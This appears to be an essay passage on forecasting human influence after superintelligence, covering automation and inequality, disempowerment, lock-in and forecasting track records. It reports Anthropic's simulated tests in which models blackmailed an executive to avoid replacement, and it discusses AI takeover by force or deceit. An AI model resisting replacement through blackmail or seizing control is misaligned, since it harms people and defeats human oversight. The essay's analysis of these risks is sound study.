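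If this is right, tastes could serve as one of Lucas's deep parameters, and a forecaster would only need to work out the new costs. But nobody can observe musical enjoyment or the ability that produces it. An economist who is free to assume hidden costs and abilities can explain any behaviour with fixed tastes, and a rival can explain the same behaviour with changing ones. The formula for family size has this problem unless someone measures φ separately.

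Becker tried to make the approach testable. He and Kevin Murphy argued that addicts with stable tastes would look ahead, so smokers would cut back before an expected rise in cigarette prices. Studies of cigarette sales seemed to confirm this. But in 2004 the economists Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard test to other goods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be addictive. Any product whose sales changed slowly from year to year tended to look addictive under the test.

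The assumption of stable tastes is still useful when researchers specify the details in advance. Boppart and Krusell's model, for example, implies that working hours will keep falling slowly as long as productivity grows steadily. If hours rose for fifty years instead, the model would be wrong. Stigler and Becker gave economists a good reason to look for costs first, but they didn't show that one always exists.

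### When people can edit their motives

All this evidence comes from people with much the same brains. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, only some 450 generations. Natural selection has changed human bodies since then, for instance by letting many adults digest milk, but there is no comparably clear case of it changing a basic motive. Keynes's forecast and the fall in births cover only a few generations. The record therefore shows what happens when circumstances change and minds stay roughly constant, so it isn't direct evidence of what would happen if technology changed minds.

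In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the writer Kaj Sotala argues that people keep their shared traits because constraints hold those traits in place, and that technology would change human dispositions beyond recognition by removing those constraints. He begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to infect anything or build a protective coat, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

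Sotala lists several human limits that might disappear in the same way. People can't merge their minds, redesign their desires or hand over all their thinking to machines, and employers can't copy their best workers. Employers could already copy Hanson's emulated humans. Love, humour and play helped people to survive and reproduce, but minds without them might do better once these limits were gone.

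The RNA example is vivid, but it is a weak analogy because Spiegelman supplied the copying enzyme and selected for speed by moving the strands on quickly, while people compete in environments they partly design. Sotala considers Bostrom's suggestion that a single world authority could control this sort of evolution, but doubts it would work. He gives no firm reason for this doubt, or for his view that humanity might vanish within his lifetime. His argument is much stronger for minds that someone can copy in an afternoon, because selection among ordinary humans would take many generations.

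A natural reply is that people would choose their alterations according to their present motives. Just as Yudkowsky's paperclip machine would keep its goal, a mother who loves her children wouldn't take a pill that made her indifferent to them, however pleasant indifference might be. If so, a forecaster could use what people want now, such as being thinner, calmer or more successful at work, to predict which alterations they will buy.

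People already make some choices of this kind. Many take semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite, to lose weight, a wish that a forecaster in 1950 would have understood. But the drug may affect other desires too. In a trial of 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, published in 2025, it reduced craving for alcohol. Those volunteers presumably welcomed the effect, but somebody who took the drug only to lose weight might also lose interest in an evening at the pub.

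Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and adjusts their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent than it did, so they make another small adjustment. Each adjustment follows from the person's current motives, but the previous adjustment partly shaped those motives. Even if people accepted only changes that preserved 95 per cent of their current concerns, about 8 per cent of their original concerns would remain after 50 changes.

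Some people who saw this coming would refuse the first step or arrange for a friend to veto later ones, and others wouldn't, as with alcohol and gambling today. Someone else may also choose the alteration. An army might want soldiers who feel less fear, and an employer might prefer staff who don't mind working at weekends. To predict those alterations, we would need to know their motives and how much power they had over the people they wanted to change.

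Present motives would therefore probably be a fair guide to the first alterations people made, but a worse guide to the next round, because the people choosing it would already want somewhat different things.

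## Whether human dispositions would still decide outcomes

People can lose their influence over events while still wanting the same things. After the Spanish conquered the Aztecs, Aztec nobles presumably still wanted rank for themselves and good marriages for their children, but anyone who wanted to predict where Mexico's gold would go had to study the Spanish. Superintelligence might likewise take influence away from all humans without changing what they want.

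A woman who owns shares and wants to stay rich will probably still want that once AI can do all paid work. Whether she succeeds depends on who or what has the power to honour her shares, and on their goals.

### A frozen ranking

The blogger L Rudolf L argued in 2024 that existing wealth would count for more once AI replaced labour. At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started earlier than SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet fell far behind it. The best scientists and founders are rare, hard to recognise, and often care about something other than pay. But anyone with enough computers could run copies of an AI that was just as good. Rich people could then buy results more easily than ever, and people without money would lose the main thing they have to sell, which is their labour.

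Scott Alexander, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, summarised and answered the argument in 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In his version, it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI does all the work, including starting companies, so nobody can work their way up.
2. Everyone gets about equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone earns the same return.
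3. Nobody takes wealth from the rich on a large scale.
4. Every fortune therefore grows at the same rate, and today's ranking freezes.

Rudolf supported the third premise with historical evidence that large falls in inequality have followed total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever deliberate policy. Even with the second premise as Alexander worded it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people also differ in how much they spend. Suppose two families each earn 20 per cent a year on their wealth. One reinvests 90 per cent of that income and the other reinvests 50 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 per cent a year. After 30 years the first fortune has grown 143-fold and the second 17-fold. The thriftier family could have started with an eighth of the other's wealth and still caught up.

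In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel expect the gap between rich and poor to keep widening. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think the coefficient would settle at perhaps 0.95 after full automation if everyone faced the same taxes, saved the same share and earned the same return, and nobody suffered a sudden loss. But rich people tend to save more, and they can buy into private companies that small investors can't. In the long run, nearly everything would belong to those who started rich, spent little and took the right amount of risk. Human dispositions such as patience would therefore still help to decide who owned what in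 this scenario.

The scenario also requires income from work to become negligible. Suppose output depends on capital K and labour L as

output = (√K + √L)².

Capital's share of income is then √K/(√K + √L). If L stays at 1, the share rises from a half when K is 1 to 91 per cent when K is 100 and 99 per cent when K is 10,000. The share rises because machines can easily replace people in this formula. They can't in the earlier bottleneck formula, 2AB/(A + B), where increasing one input from 1 to 100 while the other stays at 1 would lower its share of income from a half to 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel think capital's share stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent in the past, however much the rich accumulated, because the economy resembled the bottleneck formula. They think AI will end this.

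In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share, but argues that the share would reach 100 per cent only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital kept growing without limit. For capital to keep growing, investors must always earn enough to compensate them for waiting and for the falling value of their machines. Fast progress makes that harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, whereas capital used to lose 5 to 10 per cent. An investor who wants 4 per cent for waiting would therefore need chips to yield about 34 per cent a year.

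Restrepo (2025) reaches the more extreme result in a model where computers can do all economically valuable work. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. So people could keep their wages while owning and earning almost none of the economy.

Alexander mainly doubted the argument's assumption that so much of today's economic order would survive when almost everything else changed. Voters who tolerate large fortunes for the sake of growth might not tolerate "immortal unemployed plutocrats", and he thought it fairly likely that they would tax wealth until it grew more slowly than the economy. Families might also split their fortunes among thousands of children raised by robots. In another of his scenarios, people receive a basic income of $50,000 and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested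 half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later, so the largest inequalities might be between people born early and people born late.

Most of these objections are themselves forecasts based on human motives, such as resentment, thrift and the wish for children. Alexander doubts that institutions would stay the same more than he doubts that people would. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel. He agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several unstated ones: humans must remain the main owners of capital, they must be able to make sensible decisions among far more capable minds, and property claims of any size must be respected. The analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, similarly finds it odd that such powerful machines would still obey property law as people understood it in 2025.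 In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit calls most economic modelling of this period irrelevant or misleading because it changes a few numbers but keeps the structure of society the same.

### The landowners' mistake

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts, on historical grounds, that owners would keep their lead. When the industrial revolution began, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were well placed to profit from the enormous investment that the new factories, canals and railways needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, often without any violence.

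Millidge argues that the valuable form of capital changed from land to factories, and landowners didn't know which factories to invest in. Most of the growth went to new firms, whose founders often reinvested their own profits and needed little outside money. Even if the old owners lose only a little of their share of the economy in each round of growth, the losses add up. If they keep 99 per cent of their share each round, they have 37 per cent of it left after 100 rounds, and if they keep half, they have 3 per cent left after five.

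The decline was slow by the standards of a human life. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880. Shareholders also have an advantage over landowners, since they can buy an index fund that covers thousands of companies. But such funds mostly leave out private companies, which held 19 per cent of American corporate capital in 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2000, according to Trammell and Patel.

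The comparison depends most on who would take the role of the industrialists, who overtook the landowners with skills that land couldn't buy. Trammell and Patel expect the entrepreneurs of the future to be machines that somebody owns, so the profits would go to people who were already rich. Millidge expects machines to end up with property of their own, which would put every human owner in the landowners' position. People would presumably make the first laws on whether machines can own property. Mowshowitz points out that a ban would make it hard for machines to trade, but that without one they would probably end up owning nearly everything.

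### Sixteen doublings

Rudolf didn't expect the losers to starve. He imagined that only the United States became rich from AI and that its government gave nothing to other countries. He calculated that if American billionaires spent 1 per cent of their wealth on foreigners, they could give everyone on Earth about $500,000 after 16 doublings.

American billionaires owned roughly $6.1 trillion at the time. One per cent of that is $61 billion, or $7.63 for each of eight billion people. Sixteen doublings would multiply their wealth by 65,536, and 1 per cent of it would then be enough to give each person about $500,000. This would take 16 months if their wealth doubled every month, or 240 years if it doubled every 15 years.

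The example assumes that some very rich people care about strangers abroad and give them a steady fraction of what they own. The size of the fraction hardly matters, because if they gave 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, fewer than seven extra doublings of their wealth would make up the difference. But if they gave a fixed sum, everyone would still get $7.63 however rich the donors became. We could test the assumption of a steady fraction now by checking whether people whose fortunes grow tenfold give about ten times as much abroad. If they give the same amount as before, or spend the increase on their children and on outdoing one another, the forecast fails.

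It would also fail if the billionaires lost control of their wealth, or if the new wealth couldn't buy food and houses. Rudolf allowed for the second problem by measuring wealth by what it can buy to meet human needs, so a boom that produced only computers wouldn't count.

Alexander made a similar argument, half in jest, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published in Astral Codex Ten in January 2026. He called rule by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for all. Even under oligarchs, he argued, his readers would be fine, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, which might be enough for each of them to own a moon. This argument relies on Amodei keeping his promise after becoming unimaginably powerful, and there are few historical cases for judging whether he would.

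### People in control

Human motives would matter most if people could still give superintelligent machines orders and change those orders later. But those people might be a hundred million voters or five executives, and our shareholder's prospects would be very different depending on which.

In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay arguing that ordinary ownership would not survive, Alexander described how it might. AI developers write specifications for how their models should behave, and he expects these to keep including instructions like "serve your users well" and "don't break national law". If superintelligences followed these as their writers intended, today's officials and company boards would remain in charge. Many of them are rich and would want to preserve the existing order. A chief executive who tried to make the AI obey him alone would have to deceive or win over his safety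 staff, his shareholders and the government. Alexander noted that OpenAI's previous safety teams had criticised its chief executive, Sam Altman, then left and founded competitors.

Other commenters answered that colleagues will go along with a lot if someone gives them an excuse, and that new elites have often overthrown old ones during technological transitions. The dispute is about loyalty, ambition and the fear of prison, so a forecaster could learn from past coups and boardroom fights.

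If voters stayed in control, they would have less reason to let the shareholder keep her gains, because growth would no longer depend on rewarding hard work. Trammell and Patel think this would make redistribution easier to justify but harder to carry out. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so she puts all new investment in the other. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, but in less than a year if it earns 100 per cent. Governments would need to agree on a common tax, and a country that refused might soon outgrow the others.

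Human dispositions might no longer decide outcomes, because people may not be able to control minds far more capable than their own. Even if people kept the right to decide, they could follow their machines' advice on everything, and their motives would then be much less useful for predicting what happens.

### Choices nobody could undo

Human motives before the transition could also have lasting effects, even if human motives after it have very little influence. In 2025 Alexander suggested that the US government ask AI companies to write into their specifications that the AI should obey the government over the company in a conflict. He thought a polite letter from the White House would be enough at the time and "might have cosmic ramifications later on". If he is right, the priorities of a few officials in a single year could determine who enforces property rights for thousands of years.

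Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that such permanence is technically possible. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. A machine could keep several copies of its goals and correct any copy that differed from the majority. If each of three copies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage between checks, the chance of damage to at least two would be about three in a million, and more copies would reduce it further. Bostrom's track hypothesis is the extreme case, in which the values of the first superintelligence's builders determine everything that follows.

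However, preserving a text doesn't settle how to apply it. An instruction to protect private property leaves open whether a copied mind owns itself. Past attempts at permanence have also failed. Landowners once used entails, legal arrangements that stopped heirs from selling the family estate. Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished these one to two centuries ago. Legislators had the power to override the wishes of landowners who had died. A permanent order would need an enforcer that nobody could overrule, and rivals might prevent one from emerging.

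If one did emerge, forecasting would be extremely hard beforehand, since the outcome could depend on who attended a single meeting. Afterwards it might be easier than ever, because something very powerful would be enforcing the status quo.

### Machines that take after people

Human behaviour might help predict what machines would do even if nobody controlled them, since they learned from human writing. Researchers have tested whether language models behave like people by giving both the same games and questions.

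The closest match comes from a model trained specifically to imitate people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues took a language model from Meta and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on participants whose choices weren't in its training data, it predicted them better than psychologists' specialised models did in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible. But a model can predict people's choices without sharing their goals.

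Models seem less human when they choose for themselves. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025), Yuan Gao and colleagues gave many models a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, and one who expects 19 should ask for 18. In an earlier experiment with students, 62 per cent asked for 17 or 18, and 6 per cent asked for 20. Most of the models asked for 19 or 20. The models' answers also varied with the language of the instructions and the role they were given.

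How developers train a model can greatly affect whether it cooperates. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, 2025) describes a game in which each player has 100 points to keep or put into a common pool, which is doubled and divided equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping the points. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 20 per cent. People in similar games typically contribute around half of what they have.

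In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found that the models exaggerated some human tendencies. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they more often preferred to do nothing when breaking a moral rule would do more good overall. In a second study, most models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rephrasing it could reverse their advice. The biases probably came from the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

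These tests were short and had no real stakes, and the models may have recognised some of the games from textbooks. The results suggest that human averages are a reasonable first guess about how a language model will behave, but that knowing how its developers trained it would improve the guess considerably. Future systems may also learn less from human writing and more from trial and error.

A human-like machine wouldn't necessarily be good for the shareholder either. It might share people's respect for promises, or their habit of favouring their own group. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between products, academic papers and films based on written descriptions. The models tended to prefer items described by a language model, and did so more than a small group of human judges did.

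### Losing influence all at once

Human motives would stop mattering most directly if AI took power by force or deceit. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property always depends on the power to defend it, and that a superintelligence that could keep the universe for itself would have little reason to hand it over because of human ownership records. Even if it respected contracts, it could probably persuade people to sign their property away. Several superintelligences might respect one another's property, as countries respect treaties, without including humans. This possibility is a reply to Hanson's hope that machines would protect human savings in order to protect their own.

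A machine might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence, and there is some evidence that current models will act to preserve themselves. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices. In one test, a model handling a company's email read messages showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

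Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures aren't estimates of how often this would happen in a real office. They also don't show whether the model was pursuing a goal or imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. If it was imitating those stories, a tendency it learned from people would have helped to predict its attack on them.

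In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics who expect AI to destroy the world offer no standard argument to respond to. They run Mechanize, a company whose work those critics oppose, so they have an interest in the answer. But the complaint has some force, because a forecast of a takeover is hard to test if every sign of good behaviour could also come from a machine waiting for its chance. Alexander objects that present-day training, if it succeeds, would produce machines that follow their specifications and have no wish to take over. Both sides of that discussion agreed that current models don't reliably follow their specifications.

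### Losing influence by degrees

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any AI rebelling. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. Each time AI takes over one of these roles, the institution has less reason to serve people. The losses reinforce one another. A company that earns its money from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and a government that taxes such companies depends less on its voters.

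A shareholder might hire an AI fund manager because it earned more than a human one. The companies it invested in would appoint AI directors for the same reason, and she would vote at their annual meetings as her AI adviser recommended. She would still legally own part of every company. But if the directors issued new shares to other AI-run firms, she might not understand what had happened, and there might be no human official left to complain to.

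Rudolf later wrote that his argument was mainly about power, though readers had mistaken it for advice about saving money. Since the industrial revolution, states have had to educate their citizens and give them some freedom in order to compete with other states. A government whose workers and soldiers were machines would no longer need to, and it could ignore a strike. He compared the best case to Norway, where oil income benefits everyone, but richer and more unequal. However, Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and some other oil states have used the money to govern without their citizens' consent.

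One objection is that the shareholder's AI adviser, if it served her interests, would warn her long before she lost control and might help her organise other owners. But each owner who insisted on human directors might earn less than those who didn't, so the owners could all see the problem and still fail to stop it.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive because people can have power by being able to destroy things, not only by being needed for production. If many people could do great damage, governments would have to listen to them. A reader's comment on their essay points out that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten data centres. A state that ran on machines would have little to fear from such weapons, and if it did fear them, it would have a reason to keep its population small or closely watched. The commenter's argument seems stronger, so democracy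 would probably need some other support, such as officials and machines that kept following election results when nobody could force them to.

### When competition favours something else

Competition might reduce human influence even if everyone with power wanted to preserve it. A state that spent everything on machines might outgrow one that also paid to keep its citizens comfortable, just as the emulations most willing to be copied would multiply in Hanson's scenario.

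How strong this pressure would be depends on what the more generous state promises. Suppose it produces 100 units in the first year, and its output would double every year if it reinvested everything. If it instead gives its citizens 10 units a year, its output after t years is

10 + 90 × 2ᵗ,

while a rival that gives its citizens nothing produces 100 × 2ᵗ. The generous state ends up about 10 per cent smaller than its rival and never falls further behind. If it promises its citizens 10 per cent of output every year, however, it grows by 90 per cent a year while the rival doubles. After 30 years the rival is 4.7 times as large. Competition of this kind would punish a state for letting its citizens share fully in growth, but would hardly punish it for keeping them at a fixed standard of living, which could be very high.

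This result requires the economy to keep growing fast. Once land and energy ran short, a field that grew food for people could instead hold solar panels to power machines, and feeding people would cost more each year. A 10 per cent disadvantage might also decide a war between otherwise equal rivals. But states sometimes agree to limit competition, as nuclear powers did when they capped their arsenals, and AI might make such agreements easier to monitor. And if one state or machine became so powerful that it had no serious rivals, it could treat people however it liked.

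## How to forecast when the trend may break

A shareholder who wonders what superintelligent machines would do with her property also needs some idea of how likely they are to arrive in her lifetime. She can't count how often this has happened before, because it never has. Forecasters do have a formula for such events, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated by asking how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Under his rule of succession, an event that hasn't occurred in n years has a probability next year of

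1/(n + 2).

Most histories of AI research begin with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If we count the seventy years since then without superintelligence, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 1/72 chance, or 1.4 per cent, of arriving next year. If we count from the start of farming, at least 10,000 years ago, the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. Over the next thirty years, the chance is 30 per cent with the first starting date and about 0.3 per cent with the second.

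This hundredfold gap comes entirely from the choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Counting from 1956 seems more sensible, since nobody was trying to build a thinking machine in the Bronze Age. But one could also argue for starting later, when computers became powerful enough to give researchers a real chance. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applied the rule to human-level AI at the end of 2020. Counting from 1800 gave a 7 per cent chance by 2036, and counting from 2000 gave 43 per cent.

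The rule also has a fault that no choice of date can fix. It implies that researchers had a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, which nobody familiar with ambitious research projects would believe. Davidson therefore replaces it with a more general formula, which in its simplest form is

1/(N + n),

where 1/N is the chance of success in the first year. Laplace's rule sets N at 2. Davidson compares AI with other ambitious technologies and prefers an N between 100 and 1,000. If N is 300, the chance after 70 years of failure is 1/370, not much lower than the 1/300 at the start. The long wait has told us little, and the answer depends mostly on N, which is a matter of judgement. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 8 per cent, but he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

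He meant this as a starting point and deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to succeeding. To use that evidence, a forecaster needs some theory of how AI progresses, and people disagree about how far to trust such theories.

### Similar cases or causal models

Psychologists distinguish the outside view, an estimate based on the record of similar cases, from the inside view, an estimate based on the details of the case at hand. The outside view is often more accurate. For example, people are better at predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they ask themselves when they finished last year. Picturing where and how they will shop tends to make their predictions more optimistic and less accurate.

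Hanson thinks most writing about superintelligence suffers from the same bias, because writers imagine in detail how it might happen and forget how quickly errors accumulate. In 2008 blog posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson recommended looking instead at the few past occasions when growth jumped to a faster rate. He also warned against inventing new concepts for the distant future, arguing that anyone can make up a theory, so it should first prove useful on things we know well.

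Later that year he and Yudkowsky debated the subject in blog posts published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which asks investors for millions to improve a set of tools. It plans to use the better tools to make still better ones, and to keep going in private until it can take over most industries. He thought the closest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over an industry. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small team of AI minds should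 do any better.

Yudkowsky thought the difference between Engelbart's team and an AI was how quickly their output would improve the team itself. Engelbart's engineers had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind. Yudkowsky applied Lucas's criticism of economic models to Moore's law, which he expected to change once different minds did the research. In about 21 hours, a mind running a million times as fast as a human's would experience as much time as passed between Socrates's birth and Alan Turing's death. Yudkowsky found it absurd that such minds would still need eighteen months to develop the next generation of chips.

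He also described a case where a causal model predicted a break that extrapolating the trend would have missed. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was slowly pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, so anyone going by the graph would have expected the same again. Fermi had calculated how many new neutrons each neutron would produce on average. Before one last pull he announced that this time the count would keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

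Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons. But he doesn't think the outside view is safer, because people who use it choose different reference classes. Kurzweil extended Moore's law at its usual rate, Hanson predicted a jump like the one to farming, and an online commenter put the singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have "a 0% success rate". Yudkowsky takes this disagreement as a sign that superintelligence differs more from the old cases than they differ from one another. He says he has some idea how to test explanations when people propose different causes, but he doesn't know what to do when they choose different comparisons.

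The best answer on Hanson's side is that causal models give their makers even more freedom, since someone who can choose both the causes and their strengths can get almost any result. Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions. He had criticised Hanson's model of an economy of copied workers for leaving out faster and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that every model omits something important, so leaving something out doesn't mean he thinks it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this, but pointed out that these omissions all made the estimate too low.

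Yudkowsky seems right that a change in who does the research could break the old trends. Hanson also seems right that we should put little trust in any one account of what would happen next. A forecaster can accept both points and still use both methods.

### Combining models

Suppose a forecaster is considering two models of the next thirty years. In the continuity model, the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies slow AI too, and explosive growth has a 0.5 per cent chance. In the feedback model, AI speeds up its own development, and the chance is 50 per cent. If she is 90 per cent confident in the continuity model and 10 per cent confident in the feedback model, her forecast is

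0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0545,

or about 5 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the model she thinks is probably wrong.

Now suppose she learns something that is five times as likely if the feedback model is right. For example, an AI company might double its pace of progress without hiring more people or buying more computers. She should multiply the odds on the feedback model by five, from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9. Her confidence in it rises to 5/14, or about 36 per cent, and her forecast becomes

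(9/14) × 0.005 + (5/14) × 0.5 ≈ 0.18.

One piece of evidence has more than tripled the forecast without changing either model.

Refining the continuity model would have little effect on her forecast. Doubling that model's estimate to 1 per cent would raise the forecast only from 5.5 to 5.9 per cent. Her confidence in the feedback model matters much more. With 2 per cent confidence in it she would have forecast 1.5 per cent, and with 50 per cent she would have forecast 25 per cent. The feedback model's own estimate also matters, but raising it from 50 per cent to certainty would at most double the forecast, and people's confidence in models of this kind differs by far more than a factor of two.

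The outside view is probably most useful for setting this initial confidence. A forecaster can check how often people with a plausible theory of a coming upheaval have been right, which should keep her from starting too high. She can then use the causal models to decide which evidence to look for. Davidson does something similar with several versions of his formula. He gives each a weight, then adjusts the weights according to how well each version predicted that nobody would build human-level AI by 2020. If two versions start with equal weight, and one gave this outcome a 50 per cent chance while the other gave it 25, their weights become two thirds and one third.

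Forecasters can easily overdo these adjustments. Suppose AI breaks records on three benchmarks, and each record seems five times as likely under the feedback model. Multiplying the odds by five three times raises confidence in that model from 10 to 93 per cent. But if all three records came from one unusually large training run, they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Uneventful years are also evidence. If the feedback model implies a 5 per cent chance each year of an obvious acceleration, ten years without one should lower confidence in it from 10 to about 6 per cent.

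### How forecasters have done

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, along with nearer events that might bear on them. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the organisers compared them with the forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

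Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

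The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Someone who corrected for the error about AI by expecting all technology to advance faster would have made even worse forecasts about hydrogen.

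Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This is good evidence for extrapolation in ordinary times but much weaker evidence about a break, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

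Forecasters who expected very fast change have often been too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress on the *AI 2027* scenario's quantitative measures had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario expected two years after publication would take just over three. This was a self-assessment, though an unfavourable one.

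*Checking in on AI-2027* had earlier judged one of these predictions more generously. The scenario expected AI agents to score 85 per cent on a test of fixing software bugs by the middle of 2025. The best score at the end of September was 82 per cent, which the review called "remarkably close". The score was close, but the forecast was only a few months old, so even a month's delay was a large error in the predicted pace of progress.

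Some individual predictions did far worse. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and rates it mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a prize of $1 million each. None of them did. A programmer offered to bet up to $100,000 that his project would produce human-level AI by the end of the year.

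Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was too slow about some changes and overestimated another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda, which didn't happen.

The largest current record of expert opinion is a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. Most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median alone doesn't show the variation in forecasts, about half of which came from disagreement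 between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert date for human-level AI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The superforecasters' median was 2047. To count as human-level, the AI had to outdo nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The error from 2022 seems to have continued, at least on benchmarks.

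Even the meaning of such answers can be unclear. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually say that each best matched reality. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a third of the panel to call it rapid, so these percentages aren't probabilities. The institute revised its report after readers of its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, raised this problem. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that even the "slow" scenario described something close to human-level AI.

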